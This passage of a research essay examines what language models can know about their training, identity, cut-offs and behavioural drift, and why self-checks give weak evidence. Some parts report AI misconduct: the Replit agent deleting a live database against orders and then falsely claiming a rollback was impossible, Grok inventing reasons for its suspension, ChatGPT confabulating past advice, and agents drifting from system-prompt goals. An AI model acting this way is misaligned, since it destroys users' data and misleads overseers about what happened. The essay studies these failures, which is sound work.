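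*Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, covered 190 models in eight languages. Some companies that serve models insert hidden instructions that could supply or hide a model's name. The survey screened out these cases by sending a one-token message and checking whether the system counted more input than it should have. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, and the overall rate was about 8%. A few models evidently gave most of the wrong names. A similar concentration may partly explain the higher figure from Yan and colleagues, since two models gave 20 of the 63 wrong-company answers in that study.

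The language of the question also mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. A model has the same developer in every language, so the name it gives must depend on what the training text in each language makes likely.

There are two main explanations for the wrong names. ChatGPT dominated early online writing about AI assistants, so a model with little other information might identify itself as ChatGPT. Or a developer may have trained the model on another model's replies, a practice called distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models fit the second explanation well, because between 95% and 100% of their wrong names were Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, notes that Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large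 scale. If Moonshot did so, "I am Claude" is false but reflects how the model was trained. But the models could also have picked up the name from web text containing many of Claude's replies.

Developers can also train a model to stop misidentifying itself. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for instance by asking how a museum label about the model would continue after "This creation was developed by". The share of conversations with a direct false claim about identity ranged from 0% to 82% across models. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Another language model judged the answers, with no human annotation, so the exact rates are uncertain. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had more training on their identity. Such training would teach a model the right name without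 undoing any earlier distillation, so a correct name is as weak a guide to the rest of a model's history as a wrong one.

### When the training data end

Developers usually publish a cut-off, the date when a model's training data are supposed to end. Researchers can check it by asking the model about dated events and looking for a drop in accuracy. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, chosen to be hard to answer before the events happened.

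Grok-4's accuracy dropped on questions about late 2024, matching the November 2024 cut-off declared by its developer, xAI, but the model gave its cut-off as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was further off. It gave September 2021, while OpenAI declared July 2024 and the measured drop came in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training had made it overcautious, or that its self-assessment did not match its training data. It may also have been repeating text about early ChatGPT versions, whose widely quoted cut-off was September 2021.

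A single cut-off date can be misleading even when it comes from the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's declared cut-off of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't indicate the first. Pęzik and colleagues think the two drops may correspond to different training stages. Refusals complicate the measurement, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about events it has read about.

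A model might work out its own training cut-off by checking which events it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the self-knowledge this requires, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. They asked each question once for the value alone, then again with every possible value listed twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. They measured accuracy without the numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, which put chance at about 27%.

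GPT-5 got 76% of the remaining facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right within the period its training covered and 33% right after that period. A model that dated its cut-off by its own sense of not knowing would therefore put it too early. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake and kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

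These claims depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a certain date in the past, the rate at which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

The two benchmarks also give different results for Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but Pęzik and colleagues put its likely cut-off for news at October 2023. Both could be right, because a model can learn about an event from its training data without retaining that month's unemployment rate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the small open model OLMo 2 was similarly uneven. On 18 facts that change at regular intervals, some of its answers were current as of its cut-off and others were out of date. A model's knowledge may therefore have no single end date,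 even though its last training document has a definite one.

### Early and late training material

A model can get names and dates from text, but few developers publish a full list of training stages, and a list written after training cannot have been in the training data. To know the order in which it learned things, a model will usually need an internal trace of that order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found such a trace under controlled conditions.

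They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an invented alias, either a random string or a phrase like "prickly cyan mouse", so that the model could not use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, going through each group's data five times. Afterwards, they asked about the aliases in a form not used in training, such as "What does this alias mean?", and recorded the model's activations.

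Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for the people in each of six groups. The difference between the averages for the first and sixth groups defines a direction in the space of activations. All six averages fell in the order of training along that direction, roughly on a straight line. Four separate runs with different aliases gave nearly parallel lines, so the direction may have existed in Llama before any of this fine-tuning.

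They also trained probes to classify single aliases, because averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. The probes separated the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, including for people left out of the probes' training data. Accuracy was about 80% for the more natural aliases. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones. When the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start, the probes performed at chance, as expected.

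Greater confidence about recent material does not explain most of the probes' ability to tell early training examples from late ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late examples on measures of activation size and of confidence in the next token. At most positions in the text, the probes' accuracy stayed close to that of probes trained on an equally small random sample. Matching on longer-range measures of confidence lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

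A probe reads a model from outside, so the researchers also tested whether a model could itself report the training stage. They took a different model that had gone through only two stages and fine-tuned it on some of the aliases to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It got 79.8% right on the remaining aliases, against 50% by chance. The extra training gave the model both a way to report the stage and labelled examples of "early" and "late", much as the quantization adapter received labelled precisions. It is an open question whether any model can use this trace without such training.

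The trace also seems to be tied more to people than to individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, and probes correctly identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time. So the model might encode that a person appeared recently in its training, but not much about when it learned her date of birth.

### Different histories, similar traces

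The direction looks like a timeline, but three further experiments show how easily it could mislead:

- **Re-exposure.** Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model again on one of its old groups. That group moved to the "most recent" end, and some of the others occasionally reversed their order.
- **Longer training.** They gave one group 15 passes through its data instead of five, and it moved further towards the recent end. The overall order survived. They expect that a big enough difference would reverse it, as with 30 passes followed by a stage of three, but they did not demonstrate this.
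- **Mixed training.** They trained the model on all six groups together for another 30 passes, so that all were equally recent. The original order was still visible in the averages, but the probes' accuracy in telling the first group from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%.

An alias near the recent end might come from the last stage, a repeated early stage, or an earlier stage with more training. Recency cannot be the whole explanation either, because mixed training did not erase the old order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open what exactly the direction measures.

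The general difficulty is that a model's past is underdetermined: more than one history fits its present state. In the clearest case the two histories end in exactly the same weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for a week, dislikes the result and restores the file it started from. The restored weights θ are identical, bit for bit, to what they would have been if the company had done nothing. A model's answer depends on θ, the text s and the random choice of tokens. Given the same s, the two histories therefore lead to the same probabilities for every possible answer to "Has anyone fine-tuned you and then undone it?" Better introspection would not help, because there is nothing different to introspect. (One might say that the discarded week belongs to another model's history. That depends on what "I" refers to, and the user may still want to know about it.)

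The re-exposure case is less absolute. There the weights do differ, so a better probe might distinguish repeated material from new material, and the question is how strongly the available trace favours one history over another. For two histories H₁ and H₂ and a trace x,

P(H₁ | x) / P(H₂ | x) = [P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first factor on the right is how much better H₁ predicts the trace than H₂ does, and the second is how plausible each history was beforehand. If both stages are equally common and errors are equally frequent in each, an answer that is right 79.8% of the time favours the stage it names by about four to one, while a probe with 63% accuracy favours the stage it names by only 1.7 to one. When two histories predict the trace equally well, the first factor is 1 and introspection provides no evidence about which one occurred. Any reason to favour one history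 must then come from the second factor, which usually means testimony.

These odds also depend on the model's history resembling the experiment. Real training is much less tidy than six equal stages, and companies often reuse earlier data in later stages. *Fresh in Memory* fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights and did not test whether the same trace appears when a model learns from scratch.

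However, a model's current state can rule out some training histories even if it is consistent with many others. Suppose that a model with no search tool and no hints in its prompt can say who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Its training almost certainly did not end before that date, because a lucky guess is very unlikely. The model could make this inference by itself. Failing to answer proves much less, since the model may have read about the event and forgotten it, or have learned to refuse.

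*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's release date also puts a firm limit on how recent its training data can be, provided that the weights stay fixed afterwards, as most providers' do. (A system prompt can still bring in later facts.) But someone else has to supply the release date, and the rule fails for a product like Cursor's that keeps its name when its weights change. Comparing Spark's outputs with ChatGPT's also ruled out one possible training history, but this too required evidence from outside the model, in this case another model's text.

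It seems easier to tell whether a model has trained on some material than when it did. In the six-stage experiment, the averages for groups that the model had not yet trained on were always clearly separate from the rest in at least one direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wonder whether a model could use such traces to recognise beliefs recently implanted by fine-tuning, and whether developers could make an implanted belief look old, but neither has been shown.

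### A training document recited from memory

Claude Opus 4.5 has disclosed something true about its training. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss asked it for its system message, and the output included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models often invented parts of such messages, so he regenerated the response ten times. The text came out the same each time except for one missing parenthesis. Willison (2025) waited to report it until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed the document. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's Soul* quotes her as saying that the text was "based on a real document" used in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution, which is over 35,000 tokens long according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

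Claude had reproduced a text that was in its training and not in its system prompt, so its weights must have held much of it. But Weiss had asked for the system message, and Claude presented the text as part of that. Claude got the content roughly right but was wrong about its origin, which is what matters for a question about training history. People often make a similar mistake when they remember a story but not who told it.

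Weiss's ten repetitions gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash was just as consistent about a false name. Consistency in a long passage is better evidence than consistency in a name because a passage has many more chances to vary, but a model running at a very low temperature will repeat even an invented passage almost word for word. Askell's statement settled the matter, though her phrase "based on" allows for errors in the recited text. That text could not have shown how Anthropic used the document or which of Claude's habits came from it.

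### Explanations of incidents

People ask the fourth question, why a model behaves as it does, most urgently after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 an AI programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin reported that the agent then told him a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked, which showed that the claim was false. The agent also said that it had "panicked". People often give that reason for their own mistakes, but nothing in the incident shows whether it described anything in the model.

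Grok's case is simpler, because the model could hardly have known the answer. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended Grok's account. After the account was restored, Grok gave users several different reasons for the suspension, including a technical fault and its own statements about the war in Gaza. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok did not know why it had happened. A decision by the network's staff or software is not recorded in a model's weights, so unless someone gave Grok the reason in text, it could only produce a plausible one.

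A model can explain an event that never took place. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes a chat in which the user told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT explained its advice and apologised, though there had been no such conversation. Its only evidence was the user's message, which it treated as a memory.

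Explaining a habit that training produced is harder still, because "I do this because of that training" is a claim about what the model would do without the training. Testing it requires a comparison with a version that did not have the training, as Macar and colleagues made with OLMo's checkpoints. If a user had asked Cursor's Composer why it kept asking clarifying questions while this habit was developing, it might well have answered that it wanted to avoid mistakes. That answer would have sounded sensible and might have described its current behaviour correctly, but it would have left out the flaw in the reward that produced the habit.

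## Detecting gradual change without a memory of earlier sessions

Cursor's engineers caught Composer's habit because their monitoring showed editing rates falling, and nobody can see a rate fall without earlier figures. Composer had no earlier figures. The problem is general, and the argument for it is short:

1. To notice a change in its behaviour, a model has to compare how it behaves now with how it behaved before.
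2. A model without stored notes brings no record of its earlier sessions into a new one.
3. So it cannot notice a change between sessions, and it would answer "I haven't noticed any change" whether or not there had been one.

The second premise holds because the core model is stateless, as Perrier and Bennett put it in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Natangelo explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) that memory features mostly put stored notes back into the prompt.

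The first premise is only about noticing a change. Someone can still tell a model that it has changed, or the model can infer this from how AI assistants usually behave.

If nine updates in ten leave a habit alone, a model that always denies having changed will be right nine times in ten. But it would give the same denial whether or not the habit had changed, so the denial doesn't help identify which update changed it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a post from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that makes much the same point: "The drift is invisible from inside the system that drifted." The post isn't evidence for the argument, because a model that was excellent at detecting drift could write that sentence just as fluently.

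### Whether training supplies a baseline

One might object that training leaves a model with some picture of how it behaves, which it could compare with its present behaviour without remembering any earlier session. For example, if that picture includes being polite and the model finds three insults in its own replies, it has reason to suspect that it has changed.

This works for large, obvious changes, provided that the model's picture of itself stays the same while its behaviour changes. But an update can change both. When Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o, its self-predictions changed along with its replies. The best case for the objection is probably Qwen2.5-72B, which described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar had trained it. An out-of-date self-description would be a suitable baseline, but Qwen gave it as a description of its current behaviour.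 To detect the change, it would have had to know that the description was old and have a current estimate to compare it with.

One session rarely gives a good estimate of a model's current behavior. Suppose a model's self-description includes a 10% rate of answers with a clarifying question, but the true rate has risen to 23%. In a session of 20 answers, it will ask four or five such questions on average, instead of the two expected at the old rate. But a model still at the old rate would ask four or more in about 13% of sessions, so a count that high in one session is only weak evidence of change.

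If the change lies outside the weights, the model's picture of itself stays fixed, but it may not describe the thing that changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studies an always-on assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software put Paul's persona into the system prompt on the first turn of each session but, because of a fault, left it out of every later turn, while keeping the conversation history. After some "heartbeat" checks, which are scheduled messages that prompt the agent to look for things to do, the assistant began to refer to Paul as somebody else.

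Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. When the software supplied the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong, and when it supplied the persona only once, 37 of 40 did. Losing the persona was not always enough: after a conversation with a person that was rich in references to Paul, the agent carried on as Paul in all 20 sessions. Contradicting a confused agent restored normal-looking conversation in 13 of 37 cases. But when he asked 18 such recovered agents in a follow-up "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, against 17 of 17 agents that still had the persona in their prompt. (He revised the coding after his judges disagreed. The original coding gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.)

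The other 17 recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, the identity that training had given the model. If one of these agents had then compared itself with what it learned about itself in training, it would have found a good match, even though it had just lost the character its user knew. It could have discovered the loss only from the earlier system prompt, which it no longer received.

### A habit that grows by half a point a week

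Slow changes are hard to detect even for someone who has measurements. Suppose an assistant asks an unnecessary clarifying question in 10% of its answers, and this share rises by 0.5 percentage points a week. Each week, a tester sends it 400 new prompts and counts the unnecessary questions.

A share p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Here that is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The difference between two such weekly figures has a standard error of about √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points, more than four times the true weekly rise. A tester who raises an alarm whenever a figure exceeds the previous one by two standard errors of the difference will do so in 3–4% of weeks, compared with about 2% if nothing were changing.

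The comparison with the original record looks quite different:

| Week | True rate | Expected rise since the week before, in standard errors | Expected rise since the start, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 17.5% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 26 | 23% | 0.2 | 5.0 |

After 26 weeks, the share has risen 13 points from the start. The standard error of that difference has grown to about 2.6 points, because shares closer to one half vary more, so the rise is about five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. Someone who checks the figures every week should probably wait for three standard errors before acting, because 26 checks give 26 chances of a false alarm. The rise reaches that threshold at around week 15.

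So the baseline must stay fixed. If the tester compares each week with the average of the previous four, the expected gap stays at 1.25 points from week 5 to week 26, because the baseline rises with the habit. Keeping every weekly result is better still, since a straight line fitted to all 27 would show the upward slope at about eleven standard errors. The kind of prompt and the way of counting must also stay the same, or the effect of changing them will look like a change in the model.

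Frequent updates make each step smaller. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 26 weeks would contain about 870 updates, each adding about 0.015 points to the habit. Every checkpoint could then pass a test that compared it only with the one before.

### Notes in place of memory

Notes can supply the missing record. For example, a developer could write "clarifying questions: 10%, first week" in a file that the model reads at the start of each session. But agents often write and rewrite their own notes, which changes the baseline.

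*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) gives the instructions for one such arrangement. Every night a model turns the day's conversations into a memory of limited size, and the transcript then disappears. The model is told to keep the gist, let one-off details fade and, where something has changed, keep the newer version and note the change. That last instruction would help with a sudden change. In the example of the clarifying questions, though, each day's behaviour is so close to the previous day's that the model never has a change to note. The memory could include "sometimes asks clarifying questions" for all 26 weeks, and this would be true throughout.

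Rewriting also loses information. When an agent's working text grows too long, its software condenses it, a step called *compaction*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test suite in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them preserved most of them, which suggests that rewriting caused more of the loss than lack of space did.

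Memories saved from earlier sessions may be wrong. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories that two automatic systems had written from long conversations. About a fifth lacked support even after the checkers had searched the earlier conversation for it. One memory said that a woman was building a sports academy, when she had only hoped to found one. Errors of this sort increased as a model repeatedly extracted and merged memories. With Gemma, the share of memories that misplaced an event in time rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share that confused planned, uncertain and actual events rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other settings also varied between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't claim that the rewriting alone caused the increase. These errors are especially damaging in a baseline, because detecting change depends on distinguishing what was true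 then from what is true now.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, better isolated the effect of rewriting notes. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. The researchers then had it revise a file of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions supplied. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved them all. In other tests, unedited records of past attempts helped agents about as much as written lessons did. To address drift in the notes themselves, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes letting the agent revise its working memory but periodically reconciling that memory with a log that nobody can change.

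Giving a model notes to detect drift might cause drift, because the notes influence its behaviour. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents failed sycophancy tests 19.3% of the time on average without stored memories, and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with them.

This influence can outlast its cause. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment that changed GPT-4.1 mini's self-description from careful to decisive, then restored the original after the model had accumulated memories under the new version. The paper reports that some of the drift remained. The model could not have detected this drift by comparing its restored self-description with the original, because the two were identical.

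### A new reader of old notes

Notes can stay identical while the model that reads them changes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a replacement model often inherits its predecessor's stored notes and may interpret them differently. If the old model wrote "I keep answers brief" when its answers ran to 100 words, a new model that classifies 300-word answers as brief will report that the note still describes it. A number with a definition of what it measures would be harder to misread.

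The new model may also treat the record as an example to follow. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested for goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its system prompt, by having an agent manage investments over many steps while messages pushed it towards the opposite goal. They attributed much of the drift to the agent continuing patterns in the preceding text, and less to its distance from the original instructions.

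Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, using a goal of maximising profit and pressure to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps and the newer models hardly did. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini at step 30 and could see its history, several kept drifting. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. Most of the models didn't correct the drift, even though the system prompt stated the right goal throughout and the history showed the departures from it.

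Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, without announcing it. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The experiment does not show whether they missed the change or gave more weight to their own earlier actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. To isolate the effect of inheritance, *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) sets out a comparison between a model working from its predecessor's history and the same model working from the history it would have built up itself.

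### Noticing a replaced word

A model needs no notes within a single session, because its earlier text is still in its context. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone tampers with that text. The test put simple factual questions to 19 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 72 billion weights. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each model went through 10,100 trials, which paired 100 questions with 101 substitute words.

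Cetoli measured each model's surprisal, s = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. He averaged this over the eight tokens after each swap and subtracted the average for an undisturbed answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54 nats (natural-log units). A jury of three of the 19 models then classified the replies.

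| What the reply did | Share of replies, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually gave it an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After the software had inserted "Rowboat", Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% even though its surprisal rose only a third as much.

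This looks like another case where a change leaves a trace in the model that the model does not report. But surprisal is fairly weak evidence of tampering, because it would rise in any model continuing a nonsensical sentence, whoever wrote it. The test was also demanding, because nobody asked the models whether anything was wrong. When Lindsey did ask, Claude usually disowned a word he had inserted into its response. Cetoli's models were small by current standards, some ran at reduced precision, and he replaced only one word, so the result does not show that frontier models would miss the swap if asked.

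Gradual drift would be harder to notice than "canoe" because a model's current weights determine both what it writes and how surprising that text is to it. If an update makes clarifying questions more likely, it also makes them less surprising to the updated model.

### Drift within a long session

Some published figures on drift in long-running agents come from simulations rather than measurements. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure follows from the assumptions built into its simulation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 long, real sessions donated by programmers and other users of coding agents.

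They copied a session at some point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so that the question could not affect the session itself. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant, and the drift gap was

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

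A model's self-report can depend on what else is in the session. For instance, a model said it had no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language after filler, but chose Python when asked after hours of coding.

In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The session was a Claude transcript, so other companies' models were reacting to another model's history. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of only 0.165, and other judges disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero. The ranking of models was more stable than the size of the gap. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, with a gap of 1.20, and GPT-6 hardly drifted.

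The drift had already appeared at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into a session, and then declined slightly. A model that compared its latest replies with those from that point on would have found little difference, because the earlier replies had drifted too. Ding and colleagues could see the drift only because they had a control from outside the session. Compaction didn't remove it, as the gap changed by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences, together with a sample of the expected format, brought the scores close to the maximum, even in models that had barely drifted. The reminder therefore seems to reset the manner of the replies without the model detecting any drift.

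### Shangri-La and the value of a memory

An accurate memory can also fail as evidence, as in a case the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described in 2003. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route there. On heads she goes by the mountains, and on tails by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with one of the mountains. Otherwise they will leave her memory alone. She knows all this in advance.

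If the coin lands heads, she takes the mountain path and is certain of where she is because she can see it. Arntzenius argues that once she arrives, with her memory untouched, she should be only 50% confident that she came by the mountains, because she would remember mountains either way. Her confidence has to fall although she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing new about the coin. This is a problem for the standard rule that people should revise their beliefs only in response to new evidence.

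The mere possibility of a false memory doesn't have this effect. Let r be the probability that a traveller who went by the sea arrives with a memory of the mountains. Then

P(mountains | memory of mountains) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1 / (1 + r).

With r = 1, as in the story, this is 50%. If the guardians replaced the memories of only one sea traveller in a hundred, it would be 99%. On this analysis, a memory is good evidence to the extent that it would have been different had the past been different.

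*Memory, Belief and Time* (Weatherson 2015) disputes the 50%. In its version of the case, the traveller, Hugh, has a hidden camera through which his friend Laurie watches him climb the mountain path. That night Laurie can reasonably believe that Hugh came by the mountains. Nobody has interfered with Hugh's memory either, so it is puzzling that he should have to give up a belief that Laurie may keep. Weatherson thinks that Hugh learned a fact on the mountain and still has it as evidence. He rejects the view that a person's evidence consists only of how things seem to them now, which would explain the difference by saying that Hugh's seemings are less trustworthy than Laurie's. *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a LessWrong post, takes the other side and treats a past self's beliefs as one more source of information, to be weighed by how well it connects to the present.

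The dispute is about whether Hugh may rely on his true memory, so it makes no difference for a language model without notes, which has no memory of earlier sessions. Even on Weatherson's view, such a model has kept nothing that could count as evidence.

The parallel is closer for a model with notes, but notes come from outside, so they are more like a report from Laurie than Hugh's own memory. Weatherson does not extend his view of memory to testimony, so he too would presumably want some reason to trust the notes. The model is worse off than Hugh in one respect, because he knows the guardians' rule and the odds, while a model usually has no information about how likely it is that someone has edited its notes. The guardians also leave Hugh's reasoning intact, whereas an update to a model's weights can change how it reads the notes. Asking the updated model whether it reads them correctly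 would rely on the ability in doubt.

Notes have one advantage over Hugh's memory, which is that other people can keep a copy. Laurie's view of the path was useful because the guardians couldn't change it. A developer who wants to know whether a model has drifted can likewise store the original test results where neither the model nor its updates can change them.

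## Why a self-check cannot certify its own reliability

Notes that nobody has altered can give a model a baseline, but the model still has to judge whether its present behaviour matches them, and an update may have damaged that judgement. Suppose a developer shows an updated model its old and new answers and asks whether its judgement is as good as it was. The model replies that its judgement is intact. The case against relying on this reply has four steps:

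1. The verdict "my judgement is intact" comes from the judgement in question.
2. A verdict is evidence of intact judgement only if damaged judgement would probably have led to a different verdict.
3. Some damage leaves the verdict unchanged.
4. So the verdict is weak evidence about whether that damage has occurred.

The third step is a factual claim, and it has some support. Several of the quantized models described earlier answered questions about their precision much as the originals did. An update could also, for example, leave a model convinced that 7 × 8 is 54. If the model marks its own arithmetic test by working out each sum again, it will mark 54 as correct, so it will give itself full marks both before and after the update.

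The verdict can still be true, since most updates may well leave a model's judgement intact. The argument is about how much a developer learns from the verdict.

### What one verdict is worth

Some invented figures show how the arithmetic works. Suppose one update in ten changes a model's judgement for the worse. When a model has not changed, its self-check says "unchanged" 95% of the time. When it has changed, the self-check still says "unchanged" 90% of the time. Let C stand for "the model has changed" and u for the verdict "unchanged". Then

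P(C | u) = P(u | C) P(C) / [P(u | C) P(C) + P(u | not C) P(not C)]

= (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.945 ≈ 9.5%.

Out of 1,000 updated models, the reassuring verdict comes from 90 that changed and 855 that didn't. A developer who gets this verdict should therefore lower the estimated chance of a change only from 10% to 9.5%.

Now suppose she has an independent test that 95% of unchanged models pass, but only 20% of changed ones. It has the same false alarm rate as the self-check and differs only in how often changed models pass.

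| | Self-check | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Good result if the model has not changed | 95% | 95% |
| Good result if the model has changed | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a change after a good result | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Chance of a change after a bad result | 18% | 64% |

As with rival training histories, the verdict's value as evidence depends on the ratio between the first two rows. For the self-check, this is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is so close to 1 that the verdict is almost worthless. Adding pages of careful reasoning to the verdict would not help unless damaged models were less able to produce them.

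### Asking again

A developer could make up for a weak check by repeating it if the errors were independent, with each answer a fresh draw with the same probabilities, but this would be slow. Ten "unchanged" verdicts in a row would lower the chance of a change to 6.1%, and it would take about 29 to match one pass on the independent test.

Repeated answers from a model all come from the same weights. Sampling varies the wording, and rephrasing the question may bring out something the first version missed, but a fault in the model's judgement is present every time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave the same false name every time. Asking a hundred copies of a model has the same problem, because the copies share the same weights.

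In the extreme case, 90% of changed models always say "unchanged" and the rest never do, while 95% of unchanged models always say it. If a model says "unchanged", the chance of a change then stays at 9.5% however often the developer repeats the question. Repeated "unchanged" answers can even be evidence of a change. Suppose the changed models behave as before, but each answer from an unchanged model has an independent 5% chance of being a false alarm. An unchanged model then has only a 60% chance of saying "unchanged" ten times in a row, compared with 90% for a changed model. Ten such answers would raise the chance of a change to 14%.

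### Using a source of belief to vouch for itself

The first step of the argument has a long history in philosophy. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid asked whether people are right to trust perception, memory, introspection and their other basic sources of belief. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) takes up the question for perception. The natural way to show that eyesight is reliable is to check its record. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody else can look. But that person is also relying on eyesight, so a second observer hardly changes the logic, as Alston puts it. A camera only postpones the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph.

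Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when it relies on a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable. Suppose someone concludes that perception is reliable because the record shows that 97% of a large sample of perceptual beliefs were true. The conclusion isn't among the premises, so the argument is not simply "p, therefore p". But anyone who accepts the premises is already trusting perception in practice.

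Alston defends such arguments. He assumes a view of perception on which a person who seems to see a tree, and has no strong reason for doubt, is justified in believing that there is a tree. She need not first justify the claim that her eyes are reliable. She can therefore be justified in believing the argument's premises before she draws its conclusion, and the argument can give the conclusion support that it did not have. This defense works only if perception does justify beliefs in that way, which the argument itself does not show. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a later reply, argues that accepting circular arguments on these terms has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

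Alston does say that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. It also cannot give what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person has defended every premise, and every premise of each defence, until no question remains. Trying to do this soon leads back to the original claim. Alston thinks that no belief can pass this test, and that people can know a great deal anyway.

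His first limit is the one that applies to self-checks. A developer who has just changed the weights, and asks the model because she does not know what the change did, actually doubts this particular source. She is like someone a circular argument cannot persuade, though the same argument might be useful to a person without that doubt.

### Evidence that one's reasoning is impaired

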